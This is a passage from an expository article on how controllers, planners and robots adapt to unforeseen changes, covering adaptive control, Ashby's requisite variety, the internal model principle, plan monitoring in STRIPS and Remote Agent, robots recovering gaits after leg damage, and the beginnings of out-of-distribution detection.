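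With these repairs, designers again have to choose a limit in advance, as they do with the uncertainty set in robust control. For Rohrs's machine, a limit of 10 keeps the gain well below 17, but if the machine later changed and needed a gain of 12, the controller could not reach it. Raising the limit lets the controller handle larger changes but gives less protection from the controller's own mistakes.

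### Learning to fly in wind

Recent systems often use a neural network to learn the part of the motion that the equations don't capture. Researchers have also used learned adaptation in legged robots. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), researchers flew a 38-gram drone in a figure of eight while fans blew air at 7.62 metres per second. The network trained during the flight on the difference between predicted and actual motion. Training started only once the drone had collected enough data, and the controller didn't use the network's predictions until after the first update.

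*Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) compares two controllers that were identical except that one adapted its prediction model during flight. Each controller flew a small drone in still air and in winds of 3.75 and 5 metres per second. In a separate hovering test, the software learned a correction and validated the new model before using it for control. Like projection, this validation limits the harm a bad estimate can do.

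*GustPilot* (2026) splits the work between a learned policy, which chooses where a 50-gram drone should go, and a conventional controller underneath, which counteracts the wind. During training, the policy earned higher rewards and finished its flights sooner with this controller than with a standard one. The researchers take this to mean that the policy could be devoted to navigation because the controller handled the gusts. They then flew the drone in winds of up to 7 metres per second.

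All of these flights took place in laboratories where motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's position. An outdoor drone's measurements are noisier and harder to learn from. The controllers did not have the exact wind forces in advance, but their designers had built them for wind, so the tests did not include an unanticipated type of disturbance.

### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby later looked for a limit that applies to all regulators, whether they adapt or not. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published in 1956, describes a game with these premises:

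1. A disturbance selects a row of a table.
2. The regulator sees which row it is and selects a column, its response.
3. The entry where they meet is the outcome.
4. No column contains the same outcome twice, so the same response to two different disturbances gives two different outcomes.

With nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator must use at least one response for three or more disturbances. By the fourth premise, those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so at least three outcomes will occur. In general, r disturbances and c responses give at least r/c outcomes. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. With V for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, it becomes

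V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The delivery robot fits the game if k is the disturbance and g is the response. Starting from an error of 1 cm, one step leaves these errors, in centimetres:

| | g = 1 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| k = 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| k = 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

A controller with all three settings can always reach zero error if it can identify k. With only one setting, it produces three different results. But if any error smaller than 1 cm is acceptable, g = 0.25 is enough for every row. Robust control similarly allows a range of outcomes so that one response can cover many disturbances.

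Dewhurst (1991) objects in *The Status of Requisite Variety* that the law is a "limited tautology" and that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss good options. Ashby had already written that the law owes nothing to experiment, since it describes how people can arrange entries in a table. The remaining disagreement is over how often the fourth premise holds. Ashby extended the law to cases where a column repeats outcomes, and also described passive defences, such as a tortoise's shell, which make many different blows equally harmless without any response. Such cases weaken the bound considerably.

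Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success either. The homeostat had 390,625 combinations and still had to find one that worked. An unforeseen event may also lead to a bad outcome whatever the response. If the robot's wheel falls off, k is zero, and no value of g will correct its course.

### A copy of the disturbance inside the controller

Wonham and his colleague Bruce Francis identified another limit in the 1970s, the *internal model principle*. It concerns perfect regulation, in which the error falls to exactly zero and stays there while the disturbance continues. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version with four premises:

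1. *Stability.* From any starting point, the whole system settles into a motion determined by whatever generates the outside signal.
2. *Perfect regulation.* Once the system has settled, the error is zero.
3. *Error feedback.* The outside signal affects the controller only through the error, so while the error is zero the controller runs by itself.
4. *Detectability.* While regulation is perfect, the controller's states are enough to tell the states of the outside generator apart.

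The controller therefore contains a faithful copy of the generator's dynamics. Once the error is zero, the controller receives no more information from outside, but it must keep producing the right correction as the disturbance changes. It can do this only if its internal state changes in the same pattern as the disturbance.

On a sloping pavement, the delivery robot removes the whole error because it keeps a running total of its corrections. Once the error reaches zero, the total stays constant, as the slope does, so the total is a model of a constant disturbance. It can't cancel bumps that alternate between left and right. The controller can cancel these if it starts from its total correction two steps earlier and subtracts half the error from that step. Because the bumps repeat every two steps, the error halves every two steps and eventually disappears. If the bumps repeat every three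 steps, some error remains.

The principle does not require the controller to identify the cause of a disturbance. A memory of past corrections cancels the effect of any constant push, whether it comes from a slope, a side wind or an unevenly packed load. The controller can therefore handle an unforeseen cause if its pattern is familiar. If the pattern is new, the controller can often still keep the error small by using strong feedback, at the risk of instability. Wonham also proves a stronger version, which replaces the third premise with a requirement that regulation remain perfect under small changes in the system. Error feedback and the internal model then both follow. He leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

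### Recovery as the definition of success

Each of these methods needs a target before it can start. The homeostat has limits for its magnets, Ashby's game has a set of acceptable outcomes, and in Wonham's theorem the target is zero error. In model-reference control the target is usually the behaviour of the undamaged machine. Dydek and colleagues derived their reference model from the X-15 without actuator faults, and said the controller's main goal was to "recover/maintain baseline closed-loop system performance".

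This is a sensible goal for an aircraft, because a pilot needs to know how it will respond. But the update law corrects improvements in the same way as faults. The MH-96's reference model for roll reached about 63% of the commanded rate after a third of a second. Suppose a model-reference controller uses the same target, and a change to the aircraft lets it reach 80% in that time. The tracking error is then positive, and the update law reduces the gain until the aircraft responds as slowly as before. If the faster response would be better, an engineer has to change the reference model, because the law contains no term for comparing targets.

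## Monitoring a plan and making a new one

If roadworks close the pavement, no setting of g will get the delivery robot to its customer. It has to detect that its route has failed and then find another. AI researchers have built systems for this since the early 1970s. These systems store facts as statements, such as "the robot is in room 2", and predict which statements each action will make true. When an observation contradicts a prediction, they change the plan, and some look for the cause first.

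### Shakey and the triangle table

Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. Its planning program, STRIPS, described each action by three sets of facts: those that must hold beforehand, those the action makes true, and those it makes false. STRIPS chained actions together until, according to these descriptions, the goal would be true.

On a real floor, a robot's wheels slip and its sensors give wrong readings. The robot could have made a new plan after every step, but STRIPS needed between 3 and 14 minutes to make plans of four to seven steps. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) rejected constant replanning as too slow. They instead used a second program, PLANEX, to run only the part of a plan that the task still needed. Fikes (1971) had introduced PLANEX in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans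 Produced by STRIPS*.

PLANEX reads the plan from a *triangle table*, which shows what each step depends on and where that fact comes from. In the 1972 paper's example, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. Slightly simplified, the table is:

| | True from the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for step 1, going to room 2 | Robot in room 1; door joins rooms 1 and 2 | | |
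| Needed for step 2, pushing the box to room 1 | Box in room 2; door joins rooms 1 and 2 | Robot in room 2 | |
| Needed for the goal | | | Box in room 1 |

To check whether the plan will work from step 2 onwards, PLANEX takes the row for step 2 and everything below it. It leaves out the column for step 2, because that step will supply those facts itself. The remaining facts, called a *kernel*, must all be true now. The table has three kernels:

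- Kernel 3 (nothing left to do): the box is in room 1.
- Kernel 2 (only the push left): the robot and the box are in room 2, and the door joins the rooms.
- Kernel 1 (both steps left): the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the door joins the rooms.

After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first and carries out the step that belongs to the first true kernel it finds. If the wheels slip and the robot is still in room 1, kernel 1 is true and the robot tries the door again. If the robot arrives back without the box, kernel 1 is true again and the robot returns for the box. If someone carries the box to room 1, kernel 3 is true and PLANEX stops. If someone carries it to room 3, which has no door to room 1, no kernel is true and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

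The stored plan also has variables in place of particular doors and rooms. If a robot finds a door locked on its way to a room, PLANEX can sometimes fill in a different door and reuse the same plan to get there through another room. Even when STRIPS had to replan, Fikes and colleagues found that a few extra actions were typically enough to return the robot to its original plan.

### Observed, expected and intended

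PLANEX detects that a step has failed but does not look for the reason. Doctors usually have to look for it, because the treatment depends on it. *Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems* (Hayes-Roth, 1993; published as a journal article in 1995) describes Guardian, an experimental program for monitoring patients in intensive care. Guardian keeps separate records of what it observes, what it expects and what state the patient is supposed to be in. When these records don't match, it starts a new piece of reasoning.

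In one scenario, the peak pressure in a patient's breathing machine rises. Guardian expected normal readings, so it begins a diagnosis. It first finds that the patient cannot inhale enough air, and from this it predicts that the patient's blood oxygen will be low. No sensor is measuring blood oxygen, but the predicted level conflicts with the intended state, so Guardian interrupts the diagnosis and raises the proportion of oxygen in the machine's air.

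When Guardian resumes its diagnosis, it finds a pneumothorax, a hole in the lung that lets air into the chest cavity, where the air compresses the lungs. Guardian now predicts that the oxygen will keep falling and that the patient may die. It plans for a chest tube to release the trapped air and leaves the rest of the plan until the tube is in. Once the pressure has dropped, it returns the oxygen supply to its earlier level.

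Guardian diagnoses common problems by matching symptoms to standard treatments, much as MYCIN did. For unfamiliar problems it uses slower causal models, some of them very general. One of its rules is that in any process where something flows, a drop in flow can come from a blockage or a leak upstream. The rule applies to both urine and inhaled air.

Guardian also has to limit how much data it processes, since about 100 measurements per patient may arrive several times a second. In an early experiment, it cut the incoming data to less than a tenth with no loss in the quality of its reasoning. Values in the dangerous ranges always pass this filter, but the designers set those ranges in advance, so a harmful change within the normal ranges could go unnoticed for longer.

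The evidence for Guardian consists of demonstrations. The version Hayes-Roth describes tracked about twenty continuous measurements and had run on a small number of simple but realistic cases.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA tested the approach on a working spacecraft in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe. Remote Agent worked from broad goals rather than the detailed, timed commands that ground controllers normally send. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* gives the example "Find your position, and fire your ion engine whenever practical". A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out the state of the hardware.

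Livingstone's model describes how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. After each command, Livingstone looks for a likely combination of working and failed components that fits the sensor readings. Suppose the executive commands the camera to turn off, but a status sensor still shows it on. If switches stick once in 1,000 commands and sensors fail once in 500 (invented rates), a failed sensor is the more likely explanation. But if a second sensor shows that the camera is still drawing power, either the switch is stuck or both sensors are wrong. Both sensors would be wrong only once in 250,000 commands, so a stuck switch is 250 times more likely. As with the robot at the bus shelter, this conclusion depends on the sensors failing independently.

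A stuck camera switch was one of the faults the team simulated in flight. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that when Remote Agent could not turn the camera off, the planner produced a new plan that left it on.

The next morning, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine on time. Two tasks inside the executive were *deadlocked*, each waiting for a signal from the other. The engineers stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete. Overnight, they wrote and tested a new six-hour scenario, which completed the rest that Friday. The mission managers accepted the scenario but rejected the code fix because the team had not tested it enough.

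The deadlock had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of chances and more than 300 hours of system testing. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues show in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that it had the same form as an error they had found two years earlier in another part of the executive. In the earlier case, a task checked for new events, found none and went to sleep. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the task did not wake for it. They had found that error with a *model checker*, a tool that goes through every order in which tasks can interrupt one another. Each check took at most 20 seconds, although preparing the simplified model took 12 person-weeks.

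Remote Agent could diagnose faults in switches and valves because engineers had modelled those parts. The deadlock was in the executive, the part that was supposed to detect failed steps and request new plans, so people on the ground had to find it.

### Computers that manage themselves

IBM brought the same cycle to business computing in 2001, because it expected computer systems to become too complex for people to administer. IBM published its first blueprint for such "autonomic" systems in April 2003. In the version that IBM (2004) presented, a program called an *autonomic manager* runs through four stages, all of which share a store of knowledge:

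1. *Monitor:* collect details from the system and organise them into situations.
2. *Analyse:* decide whether something needs to change.
3. *Plan:* work out the change.
4. *Execute:* carry it out.

If an online shop's target is half a second per page and a server failure raises the time to two seconds, the manager might start another server and measure again. According to O'Reilly's *Foundations of Autonomic Computing*, the loop takes corrective action when the current state differs from the desired one. As in model-reference control, the loop does not search for a better target.

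### When the goal should change

A surprise can also make the goal itself wrong. Suppose someone lying on the pavement blocks the delivery robot's path. A replanning system steers around the person and delivers the meal on time, which counts as a complete recovery if success is measured by deliveries.

*Goal-driven autonomy*, which researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and elsewhere developed around 2010, adds two steps to the cycle. The agent detects a mismatch and looks for an explanation, as Guardian does. It then uses the explanation to propose new goals, and decides which to pursue now and which to postpone. A robot that identified the obstacle as an injured person could call for help and deliver the meal late. Its delivery record would get worse, so a return to baseline is the wrong test for this kind of adaptation.

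Earlier systems had parts of this. Remote Agent's planner could drop low-priority goals it had no time for, and one of Hayes-Roth's simulated office robots generated its own goals to learn about unexpected features of its surroundings. But a goal-driven agent still needs a rule that links, for example, an injured person to a call for help. People usually wrote these rules in early systems, so the agent could choose a goal nobody had requested, but only of a type someone had described.

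### New combinations and new kinds

Planning handles new combinations of familiar events well. In its 1972 experiments, STRIPS had ten types of action, and its longest plan had eleven steps. That allows 100 billion eleven-step sequences of action types, before counting the different doors and boxes. Most are impossible, but nobody had to list the useful ones in advance.

Current robots benefit from this too. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) describes a robot that compares the state it expects with the state it observes as it works, and tries to repair its plan before replanning from scratch. On hard tasks it succeeded more often than a version that always replanned from scratch. In a further test with unexpected disturbances, it recovered and reached its goal in all ten trials. Ten trials is a small sample, since a robot that succeeds only 75% of the time would pass all ten in about one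 of every 18 such tests.

New kinds of event are harder to handle. In STRIPS, the robot can open a door if it is next to the door and the door is closed. Suppose fresh paint has glued the door to its frame. The robot pushes, but the door stays closed, so both conditions are still true. Under the rule that Fikes and colleagues give, PLANEX keeps selecting the same action. To try another route, it would need a fact such as "this door will not open", but STRIPS's description of doors has only "open" and "closed".

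Remote Agent encountered an event outside its model during the Friday run. Because of a fault in supporting software, it never received confirmation of a change in the ion engine. It correctly stopped the engine's startup, but from then on its record of the spacecraft's state was wrong. Nayak and colleagues call the fault out of scope for the experiment and say the discrepancy fortunately proved harmless.

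Whether an event is a new combination or a new kind depends on how general the model is. Guardian's rule about flows would cover a blockage in an organ its designers had never considered, provided someone had described the organ as carrying a flow. A model with broader concepts can therefore treat some new kinds of event as new combinations. It also makes diagnosis slower, because there are more possible causes to check. It does not help with a cause that fits none of its concepts, as Legionnaires' disease fit none of MYCIN's.

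Replanning also fails if the model has no action that would solve the problem. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) addresses this case with an agent that explores to learn new actions.

### Letting a language model correct the planner

People usually write a planner's model of the world and have to correct it themselves. *PSALM-V* (2025) uses a large language model to do both. The language model writes descriptions of what each action requires and changes, and an ordinary planner uses them to make a plan. If the plan fails, the language model revises the descriptions using the error messages, and the planner tries again.

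PSALM-V's success rate on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated homes, was 14% higher than RoboGPT's, the best public model in the comparison. It was also more than double the rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 working without a planner. PSALM-V also won every test game of RTFM and the cooking game Overcooked-AI. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 never produced a valid set of descriptions when they had to write the whole set in one attempt. Both are now well behind the best models, so newer ones may do better, but the result is good evidence that a system can correct its model from its own failed plans.

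However, PSALM-V was building a model of rules that stayed the same. After an unforeseen change, a planner has to find out which part of a previously correct model is now wrong. Error messages were also critical to PSALM-V's learning. A simulator can report which condition an action failed to meet, but a robot pushing at a painted door can detect only that the door is still closed.

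## Robots that recover from damage

Damage to a robot's body is the clearest test of recovery. A broken leg stays broken, so a robot that regains its speed must have changed how it walks. Researchers can also choose the damage, repeat it, and measure the robot before and after.

Engineers have usually equipped robots with sensors to diagnose faults and a prepared plan for each diagnosis. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues point out that this approach fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody wrote the right plan.

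### A robot that models its own body

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no description of how its parts fitted together. It repeated three steps:

1. Make a movement and record how the body tilts.
2. Generate 15 candidate models of the body that fit the recordings so far.
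3. Find the movement whose outcome the models disagree about most, and make that movement next.

After 16 movements, the robot took its best model, searched for a gait in simulation, and walked with it.

The third step reduces the number of trials the robot needs. Suppose one model has a short front leg and another has a short back leg. If the robot lifts both legs, the models predict the same tilt, so the result doesn't help the robot choose between them. If it puts its weight on the front leg, only one model predicts that the body will tip forwards, so the result rules out one of them. The robot found the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random.

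The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. When the robot chose its test movements, its estimate of the leg's new length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with about 5 cm when the movements were random. It used the corrected model to find a new gait and moved forward again. But after the damage, only the lengths of the limbs could change in its models, so it had no way to represent a seized joint.

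Bongard wanted few trials because a planetary rover can't run hundreds of thousands of them. "It may damage itself further or fall off a cliff," he told Scientific American. Later robots have needed less prior information. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a legged robot with 12 joints that learned to predict its own motion from a single camera, without being given a description of its body.

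### A map of 13,000 gaits

A damaged robot can recover by finding a gait that still works, without identifying which part has broken. Cully and colleagues used this idea in a method called Intelligent Trial and Error, which they tested on a six-legged robot with 18 motors.

The robot's controller has 36 settings with 21 possible values each, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. To make the search manageable, the researchers describe each gait by six numbers, the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. Rounding these to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% gives 15,625 types of gait. A program called MAP-Elites looks for the fastest gait of each type:

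1. It simulates 400 random gaits and stores the fastest of each type.
2. It copies a stored gait at random and gives each setting a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulates the new gait for five seconds and stores it if it is the first of its type or faster than the stored one.
4. It returns to step 2.

After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on one 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. The simulated robot was undamaged throughout.

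When the real robot slows down by more than a set amount, it starts to test gaits from the map. It chooses them by *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method that uses every result to predict the results of tests it has not made. After testing gait A, it revises its prediction for any other gait x, apart from a tiny allowance for noise, as follows:

new prediction for x = map's prediction for x + s(x, A) × (measured speed of A − map's prediction for A)

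Here s is the similarity between the two gaits. It is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as they use the legs more differently. Suppose a leg has broken and gait A, which the map rated fastest, reaches only 0.04 metres per second:

| Gait | Similarity to A | Predicted speed before the test | Predicted speed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| B, which uses the legs much as A does | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
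| C, which uses them very differently | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

One failed test has nearly ruled out B as well, so the robot tries C. When choosing a gait, it also adds a bonus of up to 0.05 for those whose speed is still uncertain. It stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest prediction left in the map. For example, it stops if C reaches 0.24 and no prediction exceeds 0.26.

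Cully and colleagues ran the method 40 times in each of six conditions. They compared it with a standard hand-designed gait that always keeps three legs on the ground. The speeds are in metres per second, and those for the new gaits are medians:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
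| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds, and 95% of runs took no more than 134 seconds. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

The extent of the recovery depends on the baseline. With a shortened leg, the robot walked as fast as it had with the hand-designed gait when intact. But the same search found a gait that moved the undamaged robot at 0.32 metres per second, and the damaged robot reached only three quarters of that speed.

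The map did most of the work. In simulation, Bayesian optimisation of all 36 settings without a map did not find a working gait.

The table includes the makeshift repair because a repair, like damage, changes the robot's body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) treats damage and repair alike. Its soft robot wrist relearned how to sense forces after cuts, burns and repairs, with errors 49% lower on average than those of models carried over from another state of the wrist.

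### Adapting within a second

A minute of trials is too slow for a robot that has just stepped onto oil. Another approach does nearly all the learning in simulation beforehand. In *domain randomisation*, a program trains a controller in simulated worlds that differ in properties such as friction, load and motor strength. If the controller can't detect which world it is in, it has to use movements that are acceptable in all of them, so it tends to be cautious.

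*Rapid motor adaptation*, or RMA, lets the controller estimate which world it is in. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, train it in two stages:

1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers describing the load, motors, friction and ground. One network compresses them into 8, and a second learns by trial and error to walk using those 8.
2. A third network learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands.

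The real robot uses the third network's estimates, because nobody can supply the true numbers. This works because the difference between the commanded and actual movement depends on the body and the ground, which is also why the delivery robot could calculate k from one error. The estimate doesn't have to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right movement.

Kumar and colleagues tested several controllers in simulation, in conditions that ranged slightly beyond those in training and changed about once a second:

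| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation alone | 62.4% |
| Estimates all 17 numbers | 56.5% |
| RMA, which estimates the 8 compressed numbers | 73.5% |
| Receives the true values | 76.2% |

RMA then ran on a real 12 kg robot without further training. With plastic on its feet, the robot crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs. It also descended steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although training had included no stairs. Training loads went up to 6 kg, but the robot often carried 12 kg. The indoor results, including those for loads, come from only five trials per condition.

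### LocoFormer

Half a second of history is enough for a controller to detect a slippery floor, but may be too little for it to work out how to walk with a different body. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) used a longer memory and more varied training. Its controller trained on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The robots differed in joints, proportions, weight and motor behaviour, and the controller received no description of the one it was moving.

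LocoFormer also keeps its memory after a fall. During training, the controller was rewarded for its combined performance over several attempts, so a fall that revealed something useful could help it in later attempts. A six-layer version can draw on up to about 18 seconds of experience. Its network does not change while the robot walks, so all the adaptation comes from this memory. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes this as adaptation from interaction history.

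Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on. They scored each controller by how far the robot moved towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while controllers trained on each particular robot averaged 0.99. A version that received a description of the body but had a short memory averaged 0.78.

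The researchers then altered real robots:

- **Locked knee.** They locked one knee of a four-legged Unitree Go2 while it was walking. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back, and was walking on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. Training had included no three-legged robots.
- **Stilts.** They lengthened the legs far beyond the proportions in training. The robot took a few unstable steps and then walked steadily.
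- **Cut legs.** They removed the lower part of all four legs, and with it four of the twelve working joints. At first the robot stepped in place. It then began to swing its thighs widely and walked on the stumps. The paper's main text puts this at 7 to 8 seconds, but a caption puts it at "tens of seconds".
- **Locked wheels.** When the wheels of a rolling robot locked, it began to walk. When they unlocked, it went back to rolling, which takes less energy.

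The researchers also made LocoFormer walk on two legs without ankle motors. It failed on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

These demonstrations show that one controller can find several quite different ways of moving within seconds, but Liu and colleagues give no success rates for them. Training the controller took 500 times as much computing as training one for a single robot.

### How much of the gap does adaptation close?

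Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, offer a way to score such controllers. They return to RMA's approach of estimating the change separately, and their network identifies a new load or a restricted joint within 0.4 seconds. In simulation they compare it with two versions of the same walking controller. One always receives the description of a normal Go2, and the other, the oracle, receives the true description of the altered body. The score is

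score = (R − R_none) / (R_oracle − R_none) × 100%

where R is the reward that the adaptive controller earns, and R_none and R_oracle are the rewards of the other two. If they earn 4 and 20 points and the adaptive controller earns 18, its score is 14/16, or about 88%. RMA's success rates give a similar figure. With its adaptation network switched off it succeeded 52.1% of the time, so adaptation closed 89% of the gap to the controller with the true values.

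The score measures how well a controller makes up for missing information about the robot's body, not how well the robot walks. If the damage is so bad that even the oracle soon falls over, an adaptive controller that falls at the same moment scores 100%.

Li and colleagues report consistently high scores in simulation. On a real Go2, they counted successes in ten trials per condition:

| Change | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
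|---|---|---|
| Front-right leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Front-right leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Adaptation helped in every condition. But the abstract's statement that the robot stays stable with a "fully locked leg" is too strong, since the robot failed in seven trials out of ten even with 10% of the leg's range left.

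Li and colleagues also found that a controller that maps recent history directly to movement, as LocoFormer does, generally scored worse than theirs. But they seem to have given that controller the same short history as their own method, so the result does not show how LocoFormer would have done with its longer memory.

### Was the damage unforeseen?

Some systems handle only faults that their designers listed. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, train a separate controller for each of several leg failures, and a network that identifies the failure from recent movement. That network can only choose from its list, so it would mislabel an unlisted fault, much as Dietterich's insect classifier mislabeled leaves. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a 68 kg robot that keeps walking after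 a joint suddenly loses all power, but its training included such failures. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), even the broader studies of walking with faulty joints cover "predefined fault settings".

Training under broadly randomised conditions has the same limit, although it covers a wider range of situations. Kumar and colleagues write that training "should encompass what the robot will encounter", which would mean that every situation had been foreseen. Li and colleagues' tests meet this standard, because the controller had practised every change in the table. Its training covered loads of up to 7 kg and joints restricted to anything from half their normal range to no movement at all. RMA had also trained with loads, but its 12 kg test load was twice the heaviest of them.

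The cut legs in LocoFormer are a better example of unforeseen damage, because no robot in training had that body. But the controller was partly prepared for a Go2 with cut legs, because it had learned in training to infer what kind of body it had and adapt to it. Teaching a controller to adapt in this way is probably the most that designers can do about damage nobody has thought of, and it should work best when the damaged body still resembles the bodies in training.

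Cully and colleagues' robot had not practised with any damage. The method worked when the researchers described gaits by how much each leg was used, which arguably assumes that legs will be what breaks. It also worked when they described gaits by the tilt of the body, or by six measures picked at random from 63.

Training for some kinds of damage can even make a robot worse at handling other kinds. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) compares PPO, the standard method that RAPO outperformed in the drone tests, with a method whose network connections keep changing as the robot moves. Both trained on a simulated four-legged robot with its body intact and with either front leg shortened. PPO did much better in those conditions, but the other method did better when a rear leg was shortened instead.

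Much milder changes than a lost leg can fall outside training. In *SHOES* (2026), researchers put shoes on a Go2 robot, which made its controller particularly poor at walking backwards. They then retrained a small added part of the network, which restored much of the barefoot performance. They chose this over adding shoes to the randomised training because wider training takes more resources and can make a robot overcautious.

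### When recovery fails

These methods can find a new gait only if the robot's damaged body still allows one. A six-legged robot can lose two legs and still walk, but Turrisi and colleagues note that a four-legged robot with two failed legs often has to drag its body along the ground.

The robot's search may also leave out a behaviour that would work. Cully and colleagues tested their method on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 15 runs for each kind of damage. For 12 of the 14 kinds of damage, the arm succeeded in every run, usually in under 30 seconds. For the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. The movements it needed in those two cases were not in its map, which held one arm posture for each position of the gripper. The researchers expect a more detailed map to help.

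Changing a robot's hardware can make it more likely that something still works after damage. Engineers at Northwestern University have built robots from ball-shaped modules, each with its own motor, battery and computer. Each module can roll, turn and jump by itself. Howard (2026) reports in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you* that the joined robots find new ways to move after losing limbs.

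The trials can also do harm. If each trial has a 5% chance of breaking something else (an invented rate), eight trials have a 34% chance of doing so. Cully and colleagues' search does not account for this risk. When a gait flips the robot over, the program records a distance of zero, the same as for a gait that leaves the robot standing still. A flip matters little in a laboratory but could end a mission on a cliff edge. RMA avoids deliberate trials for this reason, although Kumar and colleagues report that the robot still sometimes fails after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks catch several of its legs.

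Outside a laboratory, there may also be nobody to put the robot back on its feet between trials. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) therefore starts each short test from wherever the last one left the robot. The method chooses gaits by how well they are expected to perform over continued walking, including whether the robot survives. Across 108 simulated tasks with amputated, fractured or locked legs, this improved the final gait for all three kinds of damage. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a soft robot with an unfamiliar body and a new motor failure gets nine trials and no stored map. If none of the trials produces a better gait, the damaged robot returns to its original one.

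## Recognising inputs a model was not trained for

A damaged robot can measure that it has slowed down, but a program that labels images gets no such signal. It returns a label for every image, even if the object belongs to none of the classes it learned. Researchers have therefore built detectors for *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning those unlike the model's training data.

### Why a wrong answer can look confident

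A neural network classifies an image in two steps. It first converts the image into a list of numbers called *features*, z₁, z₂ and so on, which respond to patterns such as wheels or fur. It then gives each class k a score, or *logit*, by adding up the features with weights it learned in training:

ℓ_k = Σ_j w_jk · z_j

The *softmax* formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_i exp(ℓ_i)

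These probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for "something else". *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains that an ordinary classifier divides the entire feature space, including regions far from any training example, among the known classes.

Suppose the delivery robot's classifier was trained to recognise pedestrians, bicycles and cars. A pedestrian produces logits of 6, 2 and 1, and softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 98%. An inflatable advertising figure produces 3, −1 and −2. The evidence for every class is weaker, but "pedestrian" gets the same 98%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits.

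### The option of not answering

In the 1950s C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, calculated when such a machine should decline to answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should refuse when

1 − p > c

If a wrong label is ten times as bad as asking a person, c is 0.1 and the program should answer only when p is at least 90%.

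Chow's *reject option* is the best possible rule if the probabilities are right and the input belongs to one of the known classes. It works for a blurred shape that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, but not for the inflatable figure, which the system accepts with 98% confidence. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, teaches rejection as a closed-world method and covers the detection of new classes separately. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, write that "uncertain is not unknown", since a system may assign high confidence to an unknown input.

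### Drawing a boundary around what is known

A *one-class model* ignores the labels and describes the training data as a whole. One version fits a bell curve to the features and measures how far a new input z lies from the average μ:

d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

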